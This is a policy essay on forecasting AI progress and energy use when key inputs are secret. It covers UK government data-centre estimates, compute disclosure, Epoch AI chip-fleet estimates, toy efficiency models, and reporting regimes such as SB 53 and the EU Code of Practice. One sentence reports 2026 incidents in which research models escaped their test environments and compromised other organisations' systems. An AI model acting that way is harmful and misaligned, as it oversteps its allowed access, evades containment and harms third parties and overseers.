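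DSIT's charts allow a rough estimate of the electricity used over that period. Total demand in the medium scenario adds up to 67 gigawatt-years. Ordinary computing, growing 6% a year, accounts for about 19, leaving 48 for AI. At 90% load, that is about 380TWh. Scaling by each scenario's AI demand in 2035 gives about 590TWh for the high scenario and 260TWh for the low one. Water use is then between 0.4 and 0.9 litres per kWh, which is plausible for data centres that cool partly by evaporation. So the correction probably repeats the kind of mistake it was meant to fix, with "trillion" where it should have "billion" and "annual" where it should have "cumulative".

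### What outsiders couldn't check

Gabbatiss's test worked because DSIT had published the capacity, the conversion from capacity to electricity is simple physics, and the government had a target to compare the result with. The water test works for the same reasons. Outsiders could also find the weaknesses in the 5GW gap by subtracting one published number from another.

None of this helps much with McKinsey's demand figures, because no physical law limits how much people will use chatbots in 2035. AI demand of 5.0 to 11.2GW implies growth of 21% to 30% a year from about 0.6GW in 2024, which is a narrow range for an eleven-year forecast. Matikainen and Chanda cite the International Energy Agency's finding that the highest estimate of data centre energy demand is seven times the lowest. This suggests that McKinsey's scenarios understate the uncertainty, but only someone with the model could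 test a wider range of inputs.

In Annex B, DSIT lists events that would change the gap. More efficient AI models could lower demand, or raise it by making AI more useful. Investment in UK data centres could exceed expectations. DSIT doesn't quantify these effects, and investment may already have exceeded expectations. According to Gabbatiss, the energy regulator Ofgem counts 71 data centre projects with financial commitment, which would need about 20GW. McKinsey's highest supply scenario for 2035 is 11GW. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because developers ask the grid for more power than their computers use and some projects will fail. An outsider with the model could add these projects, assume a failure rate and recalculate the gap.

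The annex also doesn't break down the emissions total by source. By the rough electricity estimate above, the low scenario comes to about 130 grams per kWh, although it assumes a grid that reaches 50 grams by 2030. Construction, cooling and the dirtier grid of the early years must make up the difference. A breakdown would matter for policy because a cleaner UK grid would do little about emissions from making chips abroad.

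Later statements haven't filled these gaps. Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2026) records that Michael Shanks, an energy minister, called growth in data centre demand "inherently uncertain" in June and promised to keep testing a range of trajectories. The Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026) shows that the committee was still taking evidence in July, with Chanda among the witnesses. In another contract notice, DSIT (2025) had already commissioned a further study to build up an estimate of demand for AI compute from individual uses, costing up to £162,290 and due by March 2026.

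DSIT's website now marks the roadmap as the work of the previous government, but the forecasts still shape policy. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing from late November (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), gives the government's estimate that the UK will need around 6GW of data centre capacity by 2030. It also describes a voluntary agreement, published in October, that lets "exceptionally strategic" data centres generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection. The agreement makes Gabbatiss's 5% gas case look less hypothetical.

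DSIT could release most of the environmental model without first reaching an agreement with McKinsey. DSIT takes responsibility for that model's results, and its coefficients come from published literature, government projections and DSIT's own assumptions. McKinsey supplied the demand projections and the assumptions for converting chips into electricity. However, the corrected annex already charts the resulting electricity use in all four scenarios, so a public version could start from those figures. A spreadsheet with one row per year and a unit at the top of each column would let anyone check the water figure in a few minutes.

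## Forecasting when key inputs are secret

DSIT could publish its emissions model as a spreadsheet because officials already hold the numbers in it. Forecasters of AI capability often lack figures that only a developer, chip supplier or data-centre operator knows, so even if they release all their code, anyone who runs the model has to use estimates.

### What companies keep private

| Input | What it does in a model | Who knows it |
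|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Shows how much past progress came from hardware | The developer |
| Chip stocks | Limit the compute a developer or country can use | Chip makers, cloud companies and large buyers |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Multiplies compute to give effective compute | The developer, in part |
| Speed-up of the developer's own research by AI | Sets the strength of the feedback loop | The developer |
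| Ability of unreleased models | Sets the starting point | The developer |
| Data-centre load | Converts chips into electricity use | Operators and some utilities |

Forecasters often apply one rate of efficiency growth to the whole industry. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller AI systems catch up with the leading ones, does this but describes it as a simplification, because a leading company may keep its best methods secret. The leader would then be further ahead than the model shows, and everyone else would advance more slowly.

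Most capability forecasts start from the best system that outsiders can test. If a developer has an unreleased model six months ahead of that system, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the true starting point is a time horizon of about 86 hours instead of 27, and the company reaches every milestone six months before the forecast date. Outsiders mostly have to take the company's word for what such a model can do. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz discusses the 2026 incidents in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, and writes that nobody outside those labs could discover or verify what had happened.

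Data-centre load is hard to find out even for people willing to pay. Sattler (2026), in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, describes building a forecast for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group. Some owners conceal planned sites, and large technology companies often build through subsidiaries. The group found commercial databases incomplete, and its projections quickly went out of date. Public records can also make future demand look larger than it is. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, warns that developers may have filed inflated or duplicate requests for grid connections.

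### How much is missing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose each of 100 facts about their flagship models and how they build and sell them. Nine of the facts concern compute, such as the amount used in the final training run and how the company divides compute among its teams. On average, the companies disclosed 26% of these nine facts, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none.

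IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed all nine, and only they gave the compute for the final run. But IBM put the cost of its model at about $10 million and Writer put its own at $7 million to $8 million, so their figures are of little use for estimating the largest runs. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute.

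The average score on the whole index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall probably comes from a harder test, since Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but not in 2025.

Estimating how capability responds to compute requires systems with public figures for both. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked 62 systems in August 2026 and found seven that had them. Outsiders can download and run a system only if its weights are open.

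| | Systems | With a figure for training compute | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |

Costa selected these systems for the audit and doesn't present them as a complete list, but none of the closed ones from 2026 has a compute figure. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative capability results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks would affect most of them.

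Missing data can bias a trend, not just make it noisier, if the data are missing in a pattern. Suppose five developers each train a model to the same score, using 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 units of compute, and all of them publish. The average is 100. A year later, five models reach the same score with the same amounts of compute, but only the two developers that used the least compute publish, because an efficient training run is good publicity. The published average is now 70, and an outsider concludes that algorithms have become about 1.4 times as efficient, although their efficiency hasn't changed. If the two had published for unrelated reasons, the average could have been wrong in either direction, and a larger sample would have shrunk the error. When developers publish only for publicity, a larger sample would make the estimate look more precise without removing the error.

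In Costa's audit, disclosure depends on the date and on whether the developer releases its model's weights. A line fitted through the seven systems therefore describes closed models from before 2026. If capability has since come to depend less on training compute, perhaps because developers now use more compute when a model answers a question, the line can't reflect that change.

### Two histories that fit the same past

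Suppose outsiders know that a developer's effective compute has grown twelvefold a year, but the developer doesn't publish how much of that growth came from compute and how much from algorithmic efficiency. Compute might have grown sixfold a year and efficiency twofold, or compute threefold and efficiency fourfold. Both histories fit the past exactly, and if these rates continue, both give the same forecast of 1,728-fold growth over three years (12 × 12 × 12).

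Now suppose a chip shortage stops compute growing for three years, while efficiency keeps improving at its old rate:

```
if the past was 6 × 2:   1 × (2 × 2 × 2) =  8-fold growth
if the past was 3 × 4:   1 × (4 × 4 × 4) = 64-fold growth
```

In the toy model, with *r* at 1, the time horizon would rise from 24 hours to 192 (about five working weeks) in the first case and 1,536 (about three-quarters of a work year) in the second. Everybody can read the equations and run the program, but nobody outside the company can tell which answer is right. More years of the same data wouldn't help, because the two histories fit them equally well.

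Forecasters usually calculate efficiency by dividing out the growth that compute explains, so overestimating compute leads them to underestimate efficiency, and vice versa. Whitfill and colleagues used a version of this method and estimated efficiency growth at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. Their estimate also relies on a test of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open-weight families that may not resemble the closed models.

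*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This public measure tracks progress on a small, old model, so it doesn't show how fast a leading developer's private methods are improving on its largest runs.

The example also assumes that efficiency would keep growing without more compute, which there is reason to doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the estimated gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so some of the apparent steady progress in algorithms may come from scaling up. If that is still true,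 efficiency growth would fade when compute stopped growing, and 8 and 64 would both be too high.

The speed-up that AI gives to research pushes the other way. Cunningham and colleagues work out when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. Each of the three effects below is the percentage rise in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

```
feedback = effect of past progress on new progress
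         + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new progress)
```

Progress accelerates if the total is above 1 and slows if it is below. With invented values of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.88, so progress slows. If the last value is 0.8 instead, the total is 1.04 and progress accelerates. Of the three values, the last depends most on a developer's internal records.

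Cunningham and colleagues also tried real data. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and calculate a threshold of a 15% gain in AI research productivity for each one-point rise. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising. The calculation is rough, and a developer with good internal measurements might find that its own gain is above or below the threshold. Above it, three years without more compute could bring more than 64-fold growth.

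### Estimating hidden numbers from outside

The most direct way to estimate the computation used in a single training run is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI gives the example of ImageGPT, a 2020 model whose developer reported about 2,500 chip-days on a chip capable of 125 trillion operations a second. Assuming the chips ran at 30% of top speed, the total is 8.1 billion trillion operations.

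When a developer publishes none of this, Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score. This assumes that the developer uses compute about as efficiently as the others. If its algorithms are twice as efficient, the estimate will be twice the compute it used. Anyone who then calculated the developer's efficiency from that estimate would find no advantage, because the method assumes there is none. Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to leave such estimates out of studies that compare benchmarks with compute.

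Estimates of training compute can be far off. Epoch AI grades its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, meaning that the true value is probably within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively. Its estimate for GPT-4, which relies on second-hand reports, is speculative. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 31 is about two and a half years of growth in either direction.

Outsiders can estimate a whole company's compute more closely, because more people report on its electricity and spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed its capacity in units of electrical power, which makes it the only leading developer to have done so over time, despite its score of zero on compute in the transparency index. Epoch AI converts the power into H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that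 would do the same amount of computing:

```
disclosed power                               1,900 MW
after adjusting for possible errors           1,950 MW    (1,441 to 2,291)
divided by the power each type of chip uses   1.74 million H100 equivalents

(1.25 to 2.19 million)
```

The type of chip matters more than other possible sources of error, such as rounding or the one-in-ten chance that the disclosed figure also covers cooling and other equipment. With Epoch AI's figures for power use, 1,900 megawatts would run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough of the newer GB200 chips to equal 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI doesn't know exactly which chips OpenAI rents, so it assumes that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling one or two quarters earlier.

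The range in brackets is a 90% interval from running the calculation on random draws. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* that the ranges involve "some guesswork".

Epoch AI's second method starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025. At $2 an hour, renting a chip costs about $17,500 a year, so that sum would cover an average of about 930,000 chips. The fleet was growing fast, so the year-end number was higher. Epoch AI's full calculation gives 1.64 million, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

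The two methods' estimates of the fleet's size reassuringly agree to within about 6%, but their estimates of its growth, which a forecasting model needs, differ much more. For the end of 2024, the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method 506,000, so compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. If OpenAI's effective compute grew twelvefold that year, efficiency grew either 2.6-fold or 3.7-fold. At those rates, three years of efficiency gains without compute growth would raise effective compute about 19-fold or 51-fold.

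These totals also include the chips that serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that research used about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a larger share in 2024. Research compute therefore grew more slowly than the total, though outsiders can only roughly estimate how much more slowly.

The same article gives figures for five developers at the end of 2025:

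| Developer | H100 equivalents, median | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 1.3 |

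Google's and Meta's ranges are wide because both companies own huge numbers of chips and don't publish how many go to their AI laboratories. Estimates of chip ownership start from sales, which Epoch AI pieces together from earnings reports, chip makers' statements and free analyst research. Epoch AI warns that the result is no substitute for paid analyst research.

The estimate for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI widened the range because OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but it reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips, or growth that came late in the year, might explain the gap.

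Outside analysts can use data centers to check a developer's computing power without relying on what the developer says. Epoch AI estimates that a campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held chips equivalent to about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025. A second site in Mississippi would add about 200,000 if Anthropic is its main user, which is likely. Anthropic also rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above one million H100 equivalents is plausible.

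Analysts can track such sites with satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check because permits and company publications aren't enough. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to estimate the size of a Chinese data centre. It estimates from the cooling equipment that the computers draw 170 megawatts, then converts that into 81,000 H100 equivalents using information about Huawei's chips. Each unit of computing takes almost twice as much power there as in the OpenAI estimate, so an analyst who knew the power but guessed the wrong chip could misjudge the computing capacity by almost a factor of two. Satellite images also can't show who is renting the chips, or whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Coverage is partial too, as the 13 US sites in Epoch AI's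 *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* held about 15% of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide when the database opened.

### Reporting a result that depends on a secret

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast of electricity use by US data centres is a good model for reporting such results. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, used chip and server data from three commercial research firms, so an outsider would need the same data to rerun the forecast. They print a central case, then change one assumption at a time, and finally push every assumption in the same direction:

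| Case | Electricity use in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| Central case | 649 |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| 15% more custom-built AI chips | 664 |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 |
| Servers that answer AI users' requests are busier and use more power when idle | 782 |
| All assumptions at their lowest | 521 |
| All assumptions at their highest | 843 |

The forecast depends most on how servers behave when they answer users' requests, which data-centre operators can measure but outsiders mostly can't. Smith and colleagues call the last two rows a stress test and think it unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction. The 2024 edition of the report gave only a range like this, without a central value or the effect of any single assumption.

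The same approach works for the invented developer. Its effective compute grew twelvefold a year, so each guess about efficiency fixes the figure for compute. The table keeps the two tied and shows growth in effective compute over the next three years:

| Yearly growth in the past (compute × efficiency) | Compute keeps growing as before | Compute grows twofold a year | Compute stops growing | Time horizon if compute stops |
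|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 2 | 1,728-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold | 192 hours |
| 4 × 3 | 1,728-fold | 216-fold | 27-fold | 648 hours |
| 3 × 4 | 1,728-fold | 512-fold | 64-fold | 1,536 hours |

Some conclusions hold in every row. If compute stops growing, effective compute after three years is at least 27 times smaller than it would have been. The time horizon still passes a work month (167 hours) but falls short of a work year (2,000 hours). A modeller can publish these three conclusions with some confidence. Whether the horizon passes 1,000 hours depends on the secret input, and the modeller should say plainly that the model can't answer that question.

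Publishing the value at which a conclusion changes also helps. Here the horizon reaches a work year within three years only if efficiency grows more than about 4.4-fold a year, the cube root of 2,000 ÷ 24. Whitfill and colleagues' interval includes 4.4, so current evidence doesn't rule that out. Readers who later get a better estimate, or already have a confidential one, can compare it with 4.4.

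These conclusions hold for every value in the table but not for every model structure. If efficiency stops improving when compute does, the horizon stays at 24 hours, short of a work month. If AI research has begun to sustain its own acceleration, the horizon could pass a work year. No slider in the model produces either case, but a careful report would include both.

Whether a forecast should include probabilities depends on the evidence. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip fleets are reasonable because there is some evidence about each step, such as server power use. For a leading developer's efficiency growth, any probability distribution would be largely invented. Giving only bounds is more honest there, although they can be too wide to help someone who has to decide now.

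### What a developer can calculate that others can't

A developer whose compute grew sixfold and efficiency twofold can enter its true figures into the public model and learn that a three-year chip shortage would leave it with 8-fold growth. Without those figures, its rivals, regulator and investors see a range of 8 to 64. The developer can therefore plan for the shortage, by buying chips early or moving staff to algorithmic research, before anyone else knows how much the shortage would slow its growth.

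A developer can also choose which number to make public. If it opposed a legal limit on training compute, it could cite the 64 and argue that the limit would achieve little because better algorithms would make up for it. If it wanted sympathy, it could cite the 8 and argue that the limit would be ruinous. Outsiders couldn't show that it had picked the wrong history, because both fit everything it has published.

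But this advantage is limited. A developer's records show how fast its efficiency grew while its compute was also growing, so they don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. The developer could learn more from experiments, such as holding one team's compute fixed for a year, but a year is a long time in this field and competitors would not wait. Costa allows that private records may be much fuller than public ones but leaves open how much developers can infer from them.

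Forecasting the whole industry requires every company's figures, but developers can't see one another's private data either. OpenAI had to estimate Anthropic's capacity for its own investors, much as Epoch AI does for the public.

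## Ways to open secret inputs: public reporting, confidential access and intermediaries

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to tell the public how much compute it used to train a model. Options between secrecy and full publication include having a regulator collect the figure in confidence or an independent body study it and publish a trend.

| Way of opening an input | Who sees the private figure | How it can fail | Where it exists |
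|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Everyone | The law asks for the wrong facts, or the developer redacts them | California, with New York and Illinois to follow |
| Report to a regulator | The regulator's staff | Nobody uses the figure in a forecast | EU |
| Statistical survey | The agency's staff | Operators don't answer, or a total exposes one of them | US pilot survey, EU data-centre database |
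| Independent body | Its researchers | The company controls what they see or publish | UK AI Security Institute, METR |
| Range or delayed figure | Everyone, less precisely | The range is too wide or the figure too old | Parts of the EU's documentation form |
| Payment for honest reports | Whoever runs the scheme | Lying pays better | Not in California's or the EU's rules |

### Public reporting laws

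California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires them to publish, with each new model, a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A developer with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish its policy for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of its risk assessments.

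None of this is an input to a forecasting model. The law uses compute to decide who must report but doesn't require them to disclose how much was used. A report on a model that used ten times the threshold would look the same as a report on one that barely passed it.

The large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could contain evidence of what unreleased models can do, which forecasters now have to guess. But only staff who need the information may see the summaries, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The yearly public reports that begin in 2027 will cover safety incidents and whistleblowing, not these assessments.

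Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. This is better than cutting text without saying so, because readers at least learn that something is missing.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York will make developers file disclosures, publish risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the required contents of New York's model reports, and the list begins with the same items as California's. National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois will also require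 a yearly independent audit of the largest developers from 2028, with a redacted version made public. The auditors will check whether a company complies with the Act, so they will have little reason to look at its algorithmic efficiency.

A compute figure would be easy to add. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can't verify that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations if the developer keeps the count secret. Legislators could require developers to report the count, and auditors like those in Illinois could certify it.

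### What EU officials can ask for

The EU's AI Act gets much closer to forecast inputs, but the answers go to officials. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Those who sign complete the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* for each model. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose AI, can get more precise answers than national authorities can:

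| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Power of ten | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as one to three months | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |

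The figures can help a forecaster only if they are precise enough to separate growth in compute from growth in efficiency. The developer's effective compute, for example, could have grown twelvefold in a year because compute grew sixfold and efficiency twofold, or because compute grew threefold and efficiency fourfold. If last year's model took 5.0 × 10^25 operations, this year's would have taken 3.0 × 10^26 in the first case and 1.5 × 10^26 in the second. The AI Office could tell which it was, but a national authority would see 10^25 followed by 10^26 in both cases.

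However, the national authority could estimate the number of operations more precisely than the rounded entry allows, because it receives the unrounded energy figure. Suppose that figure is 100,000 megawatt-hours. Based on Epoch AI's figures for chip power draw, and assuming the chips run at 30% of top speed, this is enough for about 0.7 × 10^26 operations on H100 chips or 1.3 × 10^26 on newer GB200s. The energy figure therefore narrows a tenfold range to about a twofold one. This does little harm while the form stays confidential, but anyone designing a public version would have to round the energy figure too.

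Officials receive these entries only if the AI Office asks for them, so the office might not hold the figures. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only what is strictly necessary for the authority's task. EU confidentiality rules apply to the answers, and the form gives outside forecasters no way to request the figures.

### Developers' own forecasts

The Code also calls for forecasts from the developers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed that this part would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires each company to define risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, based on what its models can do. At least one tier must be beyond anything its models have reached. The company must then estimate when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest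 tier reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must justify the estimate, including its assumptions and uncertainties.

The AI Office can read these estimates because a developer must give it the unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving the framework. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer can remove sensitive commercial information. The chapter doesn't require the summary to include the dates, so the public has no right to see them or the assumptions behind them.

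Other reports under the Code may be more useful to a forecaster than the dates. Before releasing a model, the developer must describe how it intends to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. It must also report developments that materially change the risks, such as new architectures that use compute much more efficiently or scaling laws that suggest new ways to improve capability. This is private information about what drives growth in algorithmic efficiency. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update the report every six months. But a model that stays inside the company never triggers a report, so the AI Office may know less about the strongest system than about the best one on sale.

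The estimates could still give the AI Office a track record for each developer, which outsiders lack. If a company gives a 60% chance of reaching a tier by a given date, officials can later check whether it did. Over several years, they could learn which companies tend to reach tiers earlier than they estimated and which later.

However, developers write their own tiers, and forecasts can't be scored if the tiers are vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The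 benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but a company that combined the best practices of all 12 would score 54%. The Code requires measurable tiers, so the AI Office has grounds to send vague ones back.

Companies could also copy each other's forecasts. The Code lets them take account of forecasts they produce together, and METR (2025) has included in a template framework estimates of when higher tiers may arrive. A joint forecast could give the public an industry average without revealing any one company's forecast. But if every company submitted the average, the AI Office would learn nothing about any of them. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting between the AI Office and signatories. It covers monitoring, safety clauses and copyright, but does not mention a joint forecast.

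The AI Office would also need people to turn the reports into forecasts. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of this chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They recommended a technical foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 staff. Without such staff, developers' best evidence about the future could go unread. A foresight unit with its own public model could run it on the confidential figures, compare the result with the public version, and at least warn colleagues when the two differ widely.

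### Statistical surveys

Governments have long used confidential surveys to measure industries that don't want to expose their accounts. In *Information Is Power*, a 2026 paper for the US advocacy group ARI, Maksimov describes the 1973 oil embargo, when the US government depended on voluntary reports from energy companies and a senator said citizens were asking whether there was really a shortage. Congress responded by giving federal agencies the power to collect energy data and creating what became the Energy Information Administration (EIA).

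The EIA is running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 data-centre operators in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It asks about energy sources, electricity use, servers and cooling. In April 2026 the agency's head told Senator Elizabeth Warren that a second survey would follow, and that the answers would help shape a mandatory national one. Maksimov points out that this is only a stated intention, with no rule, funding or law behind it. The EU already has mandatory reporting. Since 2024, data centres there with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their energy use to a European database, which gives the public aggregate figures.

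Maksimov wants Congress to make the US survey mandatory and to have AI data centres report training separately from inference (running finished models for users). This split matters for capability forecasts as well as electricity bills, and Epoch AI could only estimate a similar split for OpenAI. Company reports are a poor substitute. Of the 13 major operators in a 2024 study Maksimov cites, only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centres separately from the rest of the business.

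To protect respondents, the EIA would anonymise and combine the answers before publishing them. Combining answers works well for an industry with thousands of firms, but a handful of companies own or rent most of the large AI sites. If an agency published a total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, and Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 were exactly right, the total would be 2.93 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI could subtract its own 1.74 million to find that Anthropic had 1.19 million. If the total also included Google DeepMind, OpenAI would learn only that its two rivals had 2.77 million between them. Statistical agencies usually withhold a total when one or two respondents dominate it, so they would publish national figures but few regional ones.

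A survey of buildings would also not show who uses them, because AI developers rent much of their compute. It would be more useful for forecasting national electricity demand, including the kind of forecast DSIT attempted, than for forecasting what one company will achieve. To help with company forecasts, an agency would have to survey developers too. Suppose it asked the leading developers how fast their algorithmic efficiency was growing and published only the range of answers, 2.8-fold to 3.6-fold a year. In the toy model, the two-year time horizon would then be between about 3,000 and 5,000 hours, compared with about 1,500 to 14,000 hours using the public range of twofold to sixfold.

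### Independent bodies with private access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines the results without ranking models or developers. The report found that AI systems' success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from less than 5% in late 2023 to more than 40% by mid-2025. The length of cybersecurity tasks they could complete was doubling at least every eight months or so. The institute keeps the details of its most dangerous test tasks secret to prevent misuse.

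A forecaster can use these trends to check METR's, since the institute wrote and ran its own tests. But the results only cover models released up to October 2025, and METR has since measured much faster progress on its own tasks. The institute relied on experts' estimates of how long people would need for its cybersecurity tasks, whereas METR times people where it can. The institute also says that the report shouldn't be read as a forecast. More importantly, the trends describe what released systems can do, not how much compute or what efficiency gains produced those abilities, so a forecaster can't use them to tell apart the two histories of the twelvefold developer.

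METR had deeper access when it worked with Anthropic's internal data, but Anthropic could redact METR's findings. The EU Code gives outside evaluators a stronger position. Developers must give enough evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, and they can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

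But the Code's evaluators get access to models, not to records of compute and experiments. They currently have the firmest right to publish but see little of the evidence needed for a forecasting model, while METR saw the relevant evidence but couldn't publish most of it. Combining the right to publish with access to this evidence would be an improvement. A developer could let an evaluator check a short list of figures against its internal records, and agree in advance which figures the evaluator may publish, and at what precision, whatever the results. The developer then couldn't wait to see whether the results were flattering before deciding what to release.

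### Ranges, delays and yes-or-no answers

A developer that won't publish an exact figure could publish a range, and how wide it can be depends on the question. Suppose developers reported compute in bands whose top is twice their bottom, such as 1 to 2 × 10^26 and 2 to 4 × 10^26. Two reports a year apart would fix growth only to within a factor of four, which often won't separate threefold from sixfold annual growth. Over three years the uncertainty is still a factor of four, but threefold annual growth would multiply compute by 27 and sixfold by 216, so the reports would distinguish them. If the top of each band were ten times the bottom, the uncertainty would be a factor of 100, and even three years wouldn't be enough.

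Delaying compute figures harms growth-rate estimates less than rounding them. If the twelvefold developer published its figures a year late, outsiders could still find out which of its two possible histories was true. The published level would be out of date, by about fourfold at the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, but forecasters could allow for that. The figures would also have lost much of their value to competitors. SB 53 already makes developers keep redacted material for five years, so legislators could add a date on which some of it becomes public. However, an old growth rate is misleading if the rate has just changed, as it might if AI began speeding up its own development, which forecasters worry about.

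A regulator or evaluator could reveal still less by answering a single question. In the chip-shortage example, the time horizon reaches a work year within three years only if efficiency grows more than about 4.4-fold a year. The regulator or evaluator could run the public model with the developer's confidential figure and publish only whether the horizon reaches a work year in that time. Readers would learn whether the developer's efficiency growth was above or below that threshold, and little more.

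The number of questions would need a limit. If everyone knows that efficiency growth is between twofold and sixfold, one well-chosen yes-or-no question cuts that range in half, and five narrow it to a range of 0.125, such as 3.25 to 3.375, which gives away the secret. The limit would have to apply across every body that holds the figure, since two regulators answering three questions each would reveal as much as one answering six.

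### Paying for honest reports

Confidential figures are useless if developers misreport them, and a developer may want a regulator to expect slower progress than it expects itself. Economists have worked out payment rules under which honesty is the best policy. The simplest suits forecasts of events, such as reaching a risk tier by a certain date:

```
payment = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²
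```

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a developer privately believes that the chance is 70%. Reporting 70% gives it the highest expected payment, 0.79 of the full amount. If it reports 30% to seem less alarming, it can expect 0.63.

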